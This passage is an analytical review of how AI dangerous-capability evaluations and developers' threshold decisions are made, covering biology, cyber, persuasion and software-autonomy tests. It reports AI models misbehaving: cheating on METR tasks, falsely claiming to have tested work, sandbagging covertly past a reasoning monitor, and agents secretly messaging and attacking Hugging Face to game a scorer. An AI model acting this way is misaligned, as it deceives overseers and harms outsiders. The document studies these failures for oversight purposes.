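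Two tests may disagree about a model because of measurement error, such as a small sample or poor elicitation, in which case better measurement would make the results agree. But if the designers meant different things by danger, the results would still differ even with perfect measurement. Published tests contain both kinds of disagreement, often within a single study.

### What an easy test can show

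Early evaluations relied mostly on warning signs. A model's failure on an easy task was good evidence that it couldn't do the dangerous one, and in 2023 this evidence was enough to reassure Kinniment and colleagues.

Passing an easy test proves much less than failing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time, failing otherwise because of poor elicitation, and a model without it would pass 20% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 0.7%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 35%, which is worrying but far from proof.

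Now suppose that models improve until 95% of those without the dangerous ability pass the test too. The chance that a model has the ability then stays at 10% whether it passes or fails, so the evaluator learns nothing from the test, even though the test hasn't changed.

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes how the choice of test changed the answer in biology. Models scored in the top 1% of entrants to the Biology Olympiad, but critics replied that anyone could look up the answers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had experts write questions that a search engine couldn't answer, and the best models did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour for each question. These questions still tested knowledge. FutureHouse, a start-up, then tested whether models could work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong, and the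 models did much worse than PhD-level researchers. That result was only weakly reassuring, because the researchers could use tools and the models couldn't.

A sceptic can also object to each later result. If a model diagnoses an expert's problem, a beginner might not have known what to ask. If beginners succeed in a real laboratory with the model's help, the task may have been easier than making a weapon, or a terrorist might not have such a laboratory. Each objection is reasonable, but a company that accepts them all can always ask for a harder test before it does anything expensive. The post warned that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on.

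To fix this, the post proposes starting with a test that would justify costly measures and working backwards. It imagines a large trial in which non-experts each get $50,000, three months, and a secure laboratory no better than one in a garage. Half also get an AI mentor, and the organisers see who can make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. This would be a limit evaluation, and far more persuasive than a quiz.

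A controlled test would not remove the need for a definition. The post leaves open whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough, or only 50%. One reader asked what would follow if both groups mostly succeeded. Another replied that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on AI models would do little about it. A third doubted that a layperson was the right person to test, since plenty of people have worked in a laboratory and could be paid to teach the basic skills.

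### Whether the warning comes first

Developers also use warning signs to decide when to test again. If a model fails the easy tests, they assume they can keep training it for a while before the next round. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object that nobody has justified the two assumptions behind this practice, that measurable warning signs exist for each dangerous ability and that evaluators will detect them before the ability arrives.

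They describe two ways this could fail. The gap between the easy ability and the dangerous one might be smaller than expected, so that a model acquires both between one round of tests and the next. Or some third factor might produce both at once. Better prompting, for example, could do this without further training. On a test of exploiting one common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. When other researchers connected the same model to better tools, it succeeded 71% of the time in one attempt and every time when allowed several. An evaluator relying on the first figure would have assumed a safety margin that didn't exist.

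Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but never that it has no more. This matters less for misuse because, as they acknowledge, evaluators then only have to get more out of a model than an attacker could, which seems achievable against amateurs and much harder against a state. Their objection is most serious for an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

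Neither side can settle by argument how often warnings come first. It has to be checked for each ability.

### Biology: written questions and a laboratory trial

By early 2026, the best models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning laboratory procedures and troubleshooting them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether this ability would help a beginner in a laboratory. The trial was quite similar to the hypothetical one in the blog post.

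The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and were told the goal of each task, but were given no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

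Three of the tasks made up the core of the work. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference is far too small to draw a conclusion from. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but chance could plausibly explain even that.

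Most of the contrast with the written tests comes from a difference in definition, since a written test measures the model and the trial measures a beginner using it. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the exam questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In one task, the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences, and participants with AI chose the right materials no more often than those without it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

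So a model can answer questions better than a virologist and still be of little use to a student. Which result matters depends on the threat model. The trial is much better evidence about the novices in Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds, because its participants resembled them. The written test may be a better guide when the threat is a trained biologist, who could check the model's advice.

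The trial's result is also very imprecise. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The tasks proved much harder than that, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. One more success in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group would have put the AI group ahead.

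To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks combined, the model gives a ratio of 1.32 but a simple count gives 0.79, so even the direction of the estimated effect depends on the method of analysis. Anterola and colleagues sketched a rule under which an AI model would trigger safeguards if it appeared to double the chance of a successful attack. This trial doesn't clearly show whether that threshold was met, because the interval includes both no effect and a doubling.

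Whether the models helped depends on how help is defined. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. The models barely helped people finish within eight weeks, but they probably helped beginners get further along, which might matter more to someone with two years to spare.

The trial is also a poor guide to the worst case, and gives little evidence of what a beginner could do with the models of late 2026. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Four in ten of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, but a group with thorough training in using AI might have. The models were those of mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the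 last two weeks.

### Cyberattack: single exercises and a whole network

AISI has built two kinds of cyber test. Each of its capture-the-flag exercises tests one skill in isolation. The Last Ones, which Anterola and colleagues used for their proposed trigger, is the simulated company network on which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to do this.

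The two tests gave different impressions of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It completed more than 85% of the exercises for apprentices, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to the trade publication UC Today. An evaluator who used only those exercises would have seen almost nothing new. But Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole network attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best.

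AISI's hardest exercises were more informative. No model could complete any of them before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Still, an attacker has to link many steps and recover from mistakes, and a model may have all the separate skills without being able to do that. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, an evaluation company's account of its own test, describes models that write code or analyse networks well but fail when they have to combine such tasks in sequence. Testing single tasks therefore seems more likely to overestimate the risk, because it hides these failures, although Irregular says it underestimates the risk.

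Here the warning did come first, though not by much. Anyone watching the number of completed steps could see Opus 4.6 get halfway through the attack in February, about two months before Mythos Preview finished it. A failure could go out of date even faster. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the equipment. By May a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

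The newer version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3, but that increase may be mostly noise. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes and from about 26% to 88% for six, so the same ability could easily have produced both results. More attempts would show whether the newer version is better at this test.

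More attempts wouldn't settle whether either version could break into a real company. AISI starts the model inside the network, nobody defends the systems, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The simulation may be close to a real attack on a small firm with nobody watching its computers, but for a bank the result is closer to a warning sign. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, says that tests probably need active defenders now, because models have become too capable for the simpler settings. It adds that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. An evaluator would then have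 to decide what a typical defender looks like, which is again a choice about the threat model.

Some sceptics object to the whole approach. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence, mentions their argument that the release of GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe, even though it equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence about harm, not ability, since criminals may be slow to adopt a tool and safeguards may stop some of them. The sceptics and AISI could agree on every score and still disagree about the danger, much as an evaluator applying DeepMind's threshold could disagree with one applying OpenAI's.

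### How much computing to allow

All of these scores depend on how long the evaluator lets the model work. Evaluators measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two networks, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each tenfold increase in the computing used improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

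Larger budgets help more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, although there were only 12 problems and the models varied a lot. On a set of software tasks, almost doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. On AISI's cyber exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

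Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year may therefore understate each new model's abilities by more than the last one's, an error that would delay a warning.

A low score on a small budget is a failure of elicitation if the feared attacker is a foreign intelligence service, but the small budget may be the right one if the attacker is a teenager with little money. McFadyen and colleagues similarly point out that scores at the top of the budget range show what rich attackers could do, while scores at the bottom show what poorer ones could. They recommend publishing the score at every budget in a wide range, which is good advice because readers with different threat models can then each find the figure they need.

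Feedback also affects scores. On a set of very hard academic questions, letting models submit repeated answers added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they weren't. Testing with feedback seems realistic for cyberattacks, because an intruder usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, but in a laboratory it might take weeks to discover that a piece of advice was wrong.

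Evaluators sometimes choose a small token budget on purpose. To follow progress over time, AISI estimates the longest cyber task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend. AISI says the limit understates what models can do. Without it, though, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the measure. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completes all six every time even with the limit, so they can't measure how much more it could do.

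### Software autonomy: how to score cheating

METR uses a similar measure for software work, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with more than 100 coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks would take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

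The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results under two other rules.

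| How cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, and both come from the same attempts by the same model. Running the tests again wouldn't show which is right, because the scoring rules reflect different definitions of the ability. If the fear is that a model could replace AI researchers, a faked result is worthless and should count as a failure. But finding a loophole in the test is a relevant skill if the fear is a model that gets what it wants by breaking rules. Finding one still doesn't show that the model could have done 270 hours of honest work. Marking the attempt as a failure doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly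 either, since it may never have tried.

Discarding the doubtful attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval is very wide, running from less than two days of full-time work to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years. This part of the disagreement is measurement error, and METR could reduce it with more long tasks that are harder to cheat on.

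The case also shows how propensity can affect a test of capability. METR wanted to know what the model could do, but the answer depended on what it was inclined to do. METR thinks that prompts and task wording influence how often a model cheats, so two teams could get different estimates of the same model's ability because one wrote stricter instructions.

METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible approach when the main test fails, but it meant the developer supplied part of the evidence. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.

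METR found it mildly reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because a company that catches this would probably catch worse. It said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to hide it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model could also recognise a test and fail it deliberately. Evaluators could then no longer treat failure on an easy test as evidence of inability, which was the only inference such tests had supported.

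### Persuasion: better than whom, and for how long

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, but it has since had one of the largest controlled tests of any ability on these lists. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, others chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

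AI moved opinion 5.6 points further than the best human persuaders from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than it did.

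Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

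The researchers also compared AI with professional fundraisers by giving people the chance to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the fundraisers increased them by 6.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is a firmer result than the claim that AI was more than three times as effective, because that ratio comes from dividing by the fundraisers' effect, which is uncertain (the interval runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence).

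In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those from the opinion experiments who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give after about four and a half months.

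These results are precise enough that measurement error explains little of the difference between them. Whether a model counts as dangerously persuasive depends on the definition used.

| What would count as dangerous | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| AI persuades better than the best humans tested, each working normally | Yes |
| AI argues better at a human's speed and length | No, a tie with coached debaters |
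| AI changes opinions for many months | Only slightly |
| AI makes each changed mind much cheaper | Not measured |

The last row is Karnofsky's candidate for a threshold, and it could produce the most worrying result. Even the slowed-down AI equalled champion debaters, and one company can run thousands of copies at once, while the professional fundraisers cost £140 an hour. But a campaign would have to find people willing to talk to the AI. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey, and most voters wouldn't spend 14 minutes exchanging messages with a stranger about policy. To measure the cost per changed mind, an evaluator would have to choose a realistic way to reach people.

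The fading of the effect partly supports OpenAI's decision, if persuasion failed the company's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. But people act on opinions before they fade. Someone an AI persuades just before an election may change their mind back within months, after they have already voted.

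## Developers' decisions on whether a threshold was crossed

AI companies decide for themselves whether a test result means that a model has crossed a threshold, and the result has no consequences until they do. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly explained several of these decisions, mostly in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The explanations show how a company applies a phrase like "significantly assist" to a real model that it wants to release.

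### The need that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of safeguards than it had used before. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's files. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

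Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) words this threshold in two ways. A footnote covers help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, while the main text covers people who want to "create/obtain and deploy" one. Help with production alone would meet the footnote's wording, but perhaps not the main text's.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. Its evidence was that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on stand-in tasks for weapons work. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model found its behaviour more concerning, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved only modestly, and Anthropic judged that it was not near the threshold.

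Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 safeguards in Opus 4. This was enough to require them because, under its policy, an unclear result had the same effect as a positive one. Anthropic explained that a model needed the stronger safeguards if it had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below". Without such a rule, a company could keep the weaker safeguards for as long as its tests were inconclusive, and Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold.

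Anthropic may not have based the decision on the tests, though. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had already decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger safeguards, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them working before it needed them, and to start improving them early. This was sensible preparation, but it makes the case poor evidence of how much proof Anthropic would want before adopting burdensome safeguards it had not planned for.

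The provisional label could also affect whether Anthropic had kept other promises. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. There was no difference for someone using Opus 4, but the commenter wondered whether the wording meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment, which the post accused it of changing.

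### OpenAI's provisional "High" ratings

OpenAI has also given "High" ratings as a precaution. In July 2025 it gave one in biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and in February 2026 it gave one in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

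In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the company's newest model is still "precautionarily treated as High" in biology. The High threshold is meaningful assistance to novices in creating known severe threats. OpenAI tested Astra on four sets of questions about laboratory work and gave each set an "indicative threshold" based on how experts had answered.

| Question set | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
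|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, learned only by doing the work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four. It trains the model to refuse some dangerous questions, so a low score might only show that Astra wouldn't answer. To allow for this, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which changes the result on tacit knowledge. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63.3%), and counting its 16 refusals raises the total to 54 (90%). It would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach 80%.

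The allowance is probably fair, since Astra got about 86% of the remaining 44 questions right, although the ones it refused may have been harder. Where OpenAI can't tell whether the model knows something, it assumes that it does. Even so, all four sets compare the model with experts, while the threshold is about novices. In last year's laboratory trial, novices gained much less from AI than the written tests suggested. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change the rating. It also thinks that two of the four sets may now be too easy to be informative.

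OpenAI used similar evidence to conclude that Astra had not reached the "Critical" level in biology. Astra attempted four prediction tasks, such as predicting how mutations change the way a protein works, and fell short of the indicative threshold on each. Its closest result was 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600.

OpenAI admitted that three of these four thresholds were difficult to set, and based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the numbers behind the verdict reflect people's judgement. OpenAI also dropped two older tests. In one, some interim versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many correct answers each question had.

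### Astra and the meaning of "many"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. Critical models need safeguards during development as well as at release, so OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

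OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring, just one of these measures, adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The company had also stopped some training for two weeks, but that was partly a response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, so the doubt about Astra was not the only cause of the slowdown.

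Twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI didn't specify whether Astra met it by exploiting unknown flaws or by devising new kinds of attack, but its summary closely follows the threshold's wording about unknown flaws. The published evidence fits some parts of that wording better than others.

| Words in the threshold | Evidence that OpenAI published |
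|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" (working attacks on unknown flaws) | Astra built them for a browser and for the core of an operating system |
| "of all severity levels" | Some of the flaws were severe, but there is no breakdown by level |
| "many" | The browser and operating system, 10 of 22 smaller targets modelled on parts of internal systems, and further products that Irregular tested |
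| "hardened" | OpenAI describes the browser and operating system as hardened, but Irregular saw no success against "fully hardened" targets |
| "critical systems" | Widely used software, which OpenAI doesn't name because the flaws may still be open |
| "without human intervention" | Experts gave no advice, but they noticed that the first browser version lacked some protections and told Astra to adapt its attack to the official one |

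Astra took 29 hours to break into the first version of the browser and another 12 to break into the official release. These break-ins are much stronger evidence than its perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different old flaw from memory.

Results from Irregular, an outside company, could support either decision on whether Astra crossed the threshold. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have read "hardened" as "fully hardened" and cited these results to conclude that Astra was still below the threshold.

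OpenAI chose the reading that was worse for its business. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. If OpenAI had only wanted convenient verdicts, it would probably have kept "cannot rule out" for longer, or decided that two long tests did not count as "many".

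The release began two days later despite the Critical rating. OpenAI's framework allows a Critical model to be released once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the decision depended on whether the safeguards met that standard. OpenAI's leadership judged that they did, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders. They relied on a report that the company keeps internal, partly because it could help attackers.

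The public summary reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds further protections on top of these refusals. But readers can't tell from such figures whether the remaining risk is small enough, because that depends on how often attackers try again and what they could do if they succeeded.

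### Mythos 5, below the line but dangerous

Anthropic faced a harder decision in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5. By then its policy had a lower threshold, CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but finds that it does not cross CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

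The two findings are compatible, because CB-2 is about a model that can replace a world-leading specialist, and a model could speed up a strong team without replacing anyone in it. In practice, the difference may be slight. Suppose a weapons programme needs two such specialists and has one. If Mythos 5 lets that person do the work of both, one evaluator could say the model had helped a specialist and another could say it had replaced one.

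Anthropic was also unsure about the lower threshold, CB-1. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to make such weapons. Despite its doubts about both thresholds, Anthropic treated CB-1 as crossed and CB-2 as not crossed. This may be justified, since the evidence for CB-2 could be much weaker. But the 2025 policy required the stricter safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and a "much less clear" judgement doesn't seem to meet that standard.

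Because of the danger, Anthropic nevertheless gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners and released a restricted version, Claude Fable 5, to the public. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reports that Anthropic, concerned about well-resourced actors, no longer considered its existing biological safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 therefore passes many biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

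Anthropic added major safeguards while the official answer on novel weapons was still "not crossed", so the CB-2 threshold didn't determine what it did. This is reassuring about the company's behaviour but less so about the threshold. A regulator who watched only for a crossing would have missed the change. Anthropic might also find the safeguards easier to withdraw, because no crossing had committed it to them.

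### Judging whether research has sped up

Every decision on automated AI research has been that the threshold was not crossed. In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and had not crossed the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, when it also said that the model's capabilities were on the expected trend.

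Anthropic's case on Mythos 5 included examples in which the model fell short of human researchers. In one, it said it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. In another, it tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. These are failures of propensity at least as much as of capability. Anthropic can fairly count them, since a model that lies about tests is a poor substitute for an honest researcher. But training that made the model more honest could fix these failures without giving it any new skill.

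The acceleration threshold is even harder to judge from a report on one model, because the July wording requires the doubling to last at least three generations. Only Anthropic has most of the records needed to estimate how fast progress would otherwise have been. The same difficulty applies to Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. If a sustained doubling had begun with one of these models, a verdict of "not crossed" would be correct under that wording and remain so for two more generations.

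The results of METR's outside tests have so far agreed with Anthropic's assessments. They were consistent with the finding on Mythos 5, and Anthropic reported in September that METR's work on its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also supported its assessment. This is the most useful kind of review in these cases because the results bear on whether a model crossed a threshold. Irregular and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological abilities, contributed scores to OpenAI's card, but the card doesn't include either group's view on whether Astra had crossed a threshold.

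Where there is no threshold, the conclusion depends on which adjective the developer chooses. The summary of the June card first described the risk that Mythos 5 would act against its overseers' wishes as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June, to match the detailed section. In September it raised the rating to "low" for the newer models, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The first change corrected a drafting slip and the second was a real reassessment, but both involved the same two words, and readers have no figure to show how far apart they are.

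### Caution or discretion

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any capable model, since a low score reflects only what the evaluators managed to find. But Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, for Opus 4, and OpenAI ruled out Critical in biology for Astra. The companies must therefore have some idea of how much doubt is acceptable, though they don't express it as a probability.

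A developer can reasonably act before it is sure that a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm if the model has the ability. They are worth using if the chance that it does is above 1%. If the only adequate response is to halt training at a cost of $500 million, the chance has to be above 25%. A careful company would therefore apply cheap safeguards on slight evidence but want much stronger evidence before taking an expensive step.

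A self-interested company would do the same. When the safeguards are easy to adopt, it would declare that it can't rule out that a threshold was crossed, and when they are burdensome, it would find the evidence insufficient. A cautious company and a self-interested one would differ in how they estimated the harm, most of which would fall on other people. Outsiders don't see those estimates, so they can't tell from the pattern of decisions alone which kind of company they are looking at. Astra's Critical rating is the best evidence of caution, because it was burdensome and OpenAI had an argument available for avoiding it.

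In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3, but that its decision process was breaking down and was not on track to give the right answer reliably for Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he had already called keeping the previous model at ASL-3 a "non-trivial decision".

Stelling and colleagues trace the problem to the companies' policies. Most companies use phrases like "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies they studied scored zero for involving internal auditors. As a result, outsiders struggle to predict a decision or to tell afterwards whether the company kept its commitment. Anterola and colleagues add that companies often rely on private tests, which others can't repeat.

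Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic withheld the details of its weapons scenarios to avoid encouraging misuse, and OpenAI had good reason not to name software with unfixed flaws. But the companies also choose which results to publish and how to describe them, so an outsider can't tell how much of the evidence contradicted their conclusions. These threshold decisions come from two companies that publish far more than most, so they are a poor guide to how the rest of the industry decides.

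If a company wrongly decides that a model is below a threshold, its report may look just like a correct one until somebody gets hurt. The opposite mistake is easier to spot because it inconveniences customers, who will complain. OpenAI examined one way a model could be wrongly placed below a threshold by instructing Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, whereas it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI did not report that Astra had ever underperformed without being told to, but it concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to do so covertly.

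## Incidents and open-ended searches: what the lists missed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI models had attacked outsiders during tests of the models' cyber skills. Such incidents are a useful check on the lists of dangerous capabilities because they happen whether or not anyone anticipated them. If the lists were complete, they would include the abilities involved, and ideally somebody would already have been testing for them.

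A surprising event doesn't always mean that a list of dangerous capabilities is incomplete. The model may have been inclined to do something that everyone knew it could do, or the people running the test may have set it up badly, and adding capabilities to the list would fix neither problem.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, which began on 11 July.

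The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden texts without solving the tasks, but they had read that the scorer would check how they got the texts. METR concludes that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

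Every relevant list included the ability to break into computers. It was one of the nine capabilities on the 2023 list, OpenAI tracked it, and ExploitGym tested it. That list also mentions breaking out of a local environment, under self-proliferation. OpenAI was less prepared for a breakout, since undermining safeguards was only a research category.

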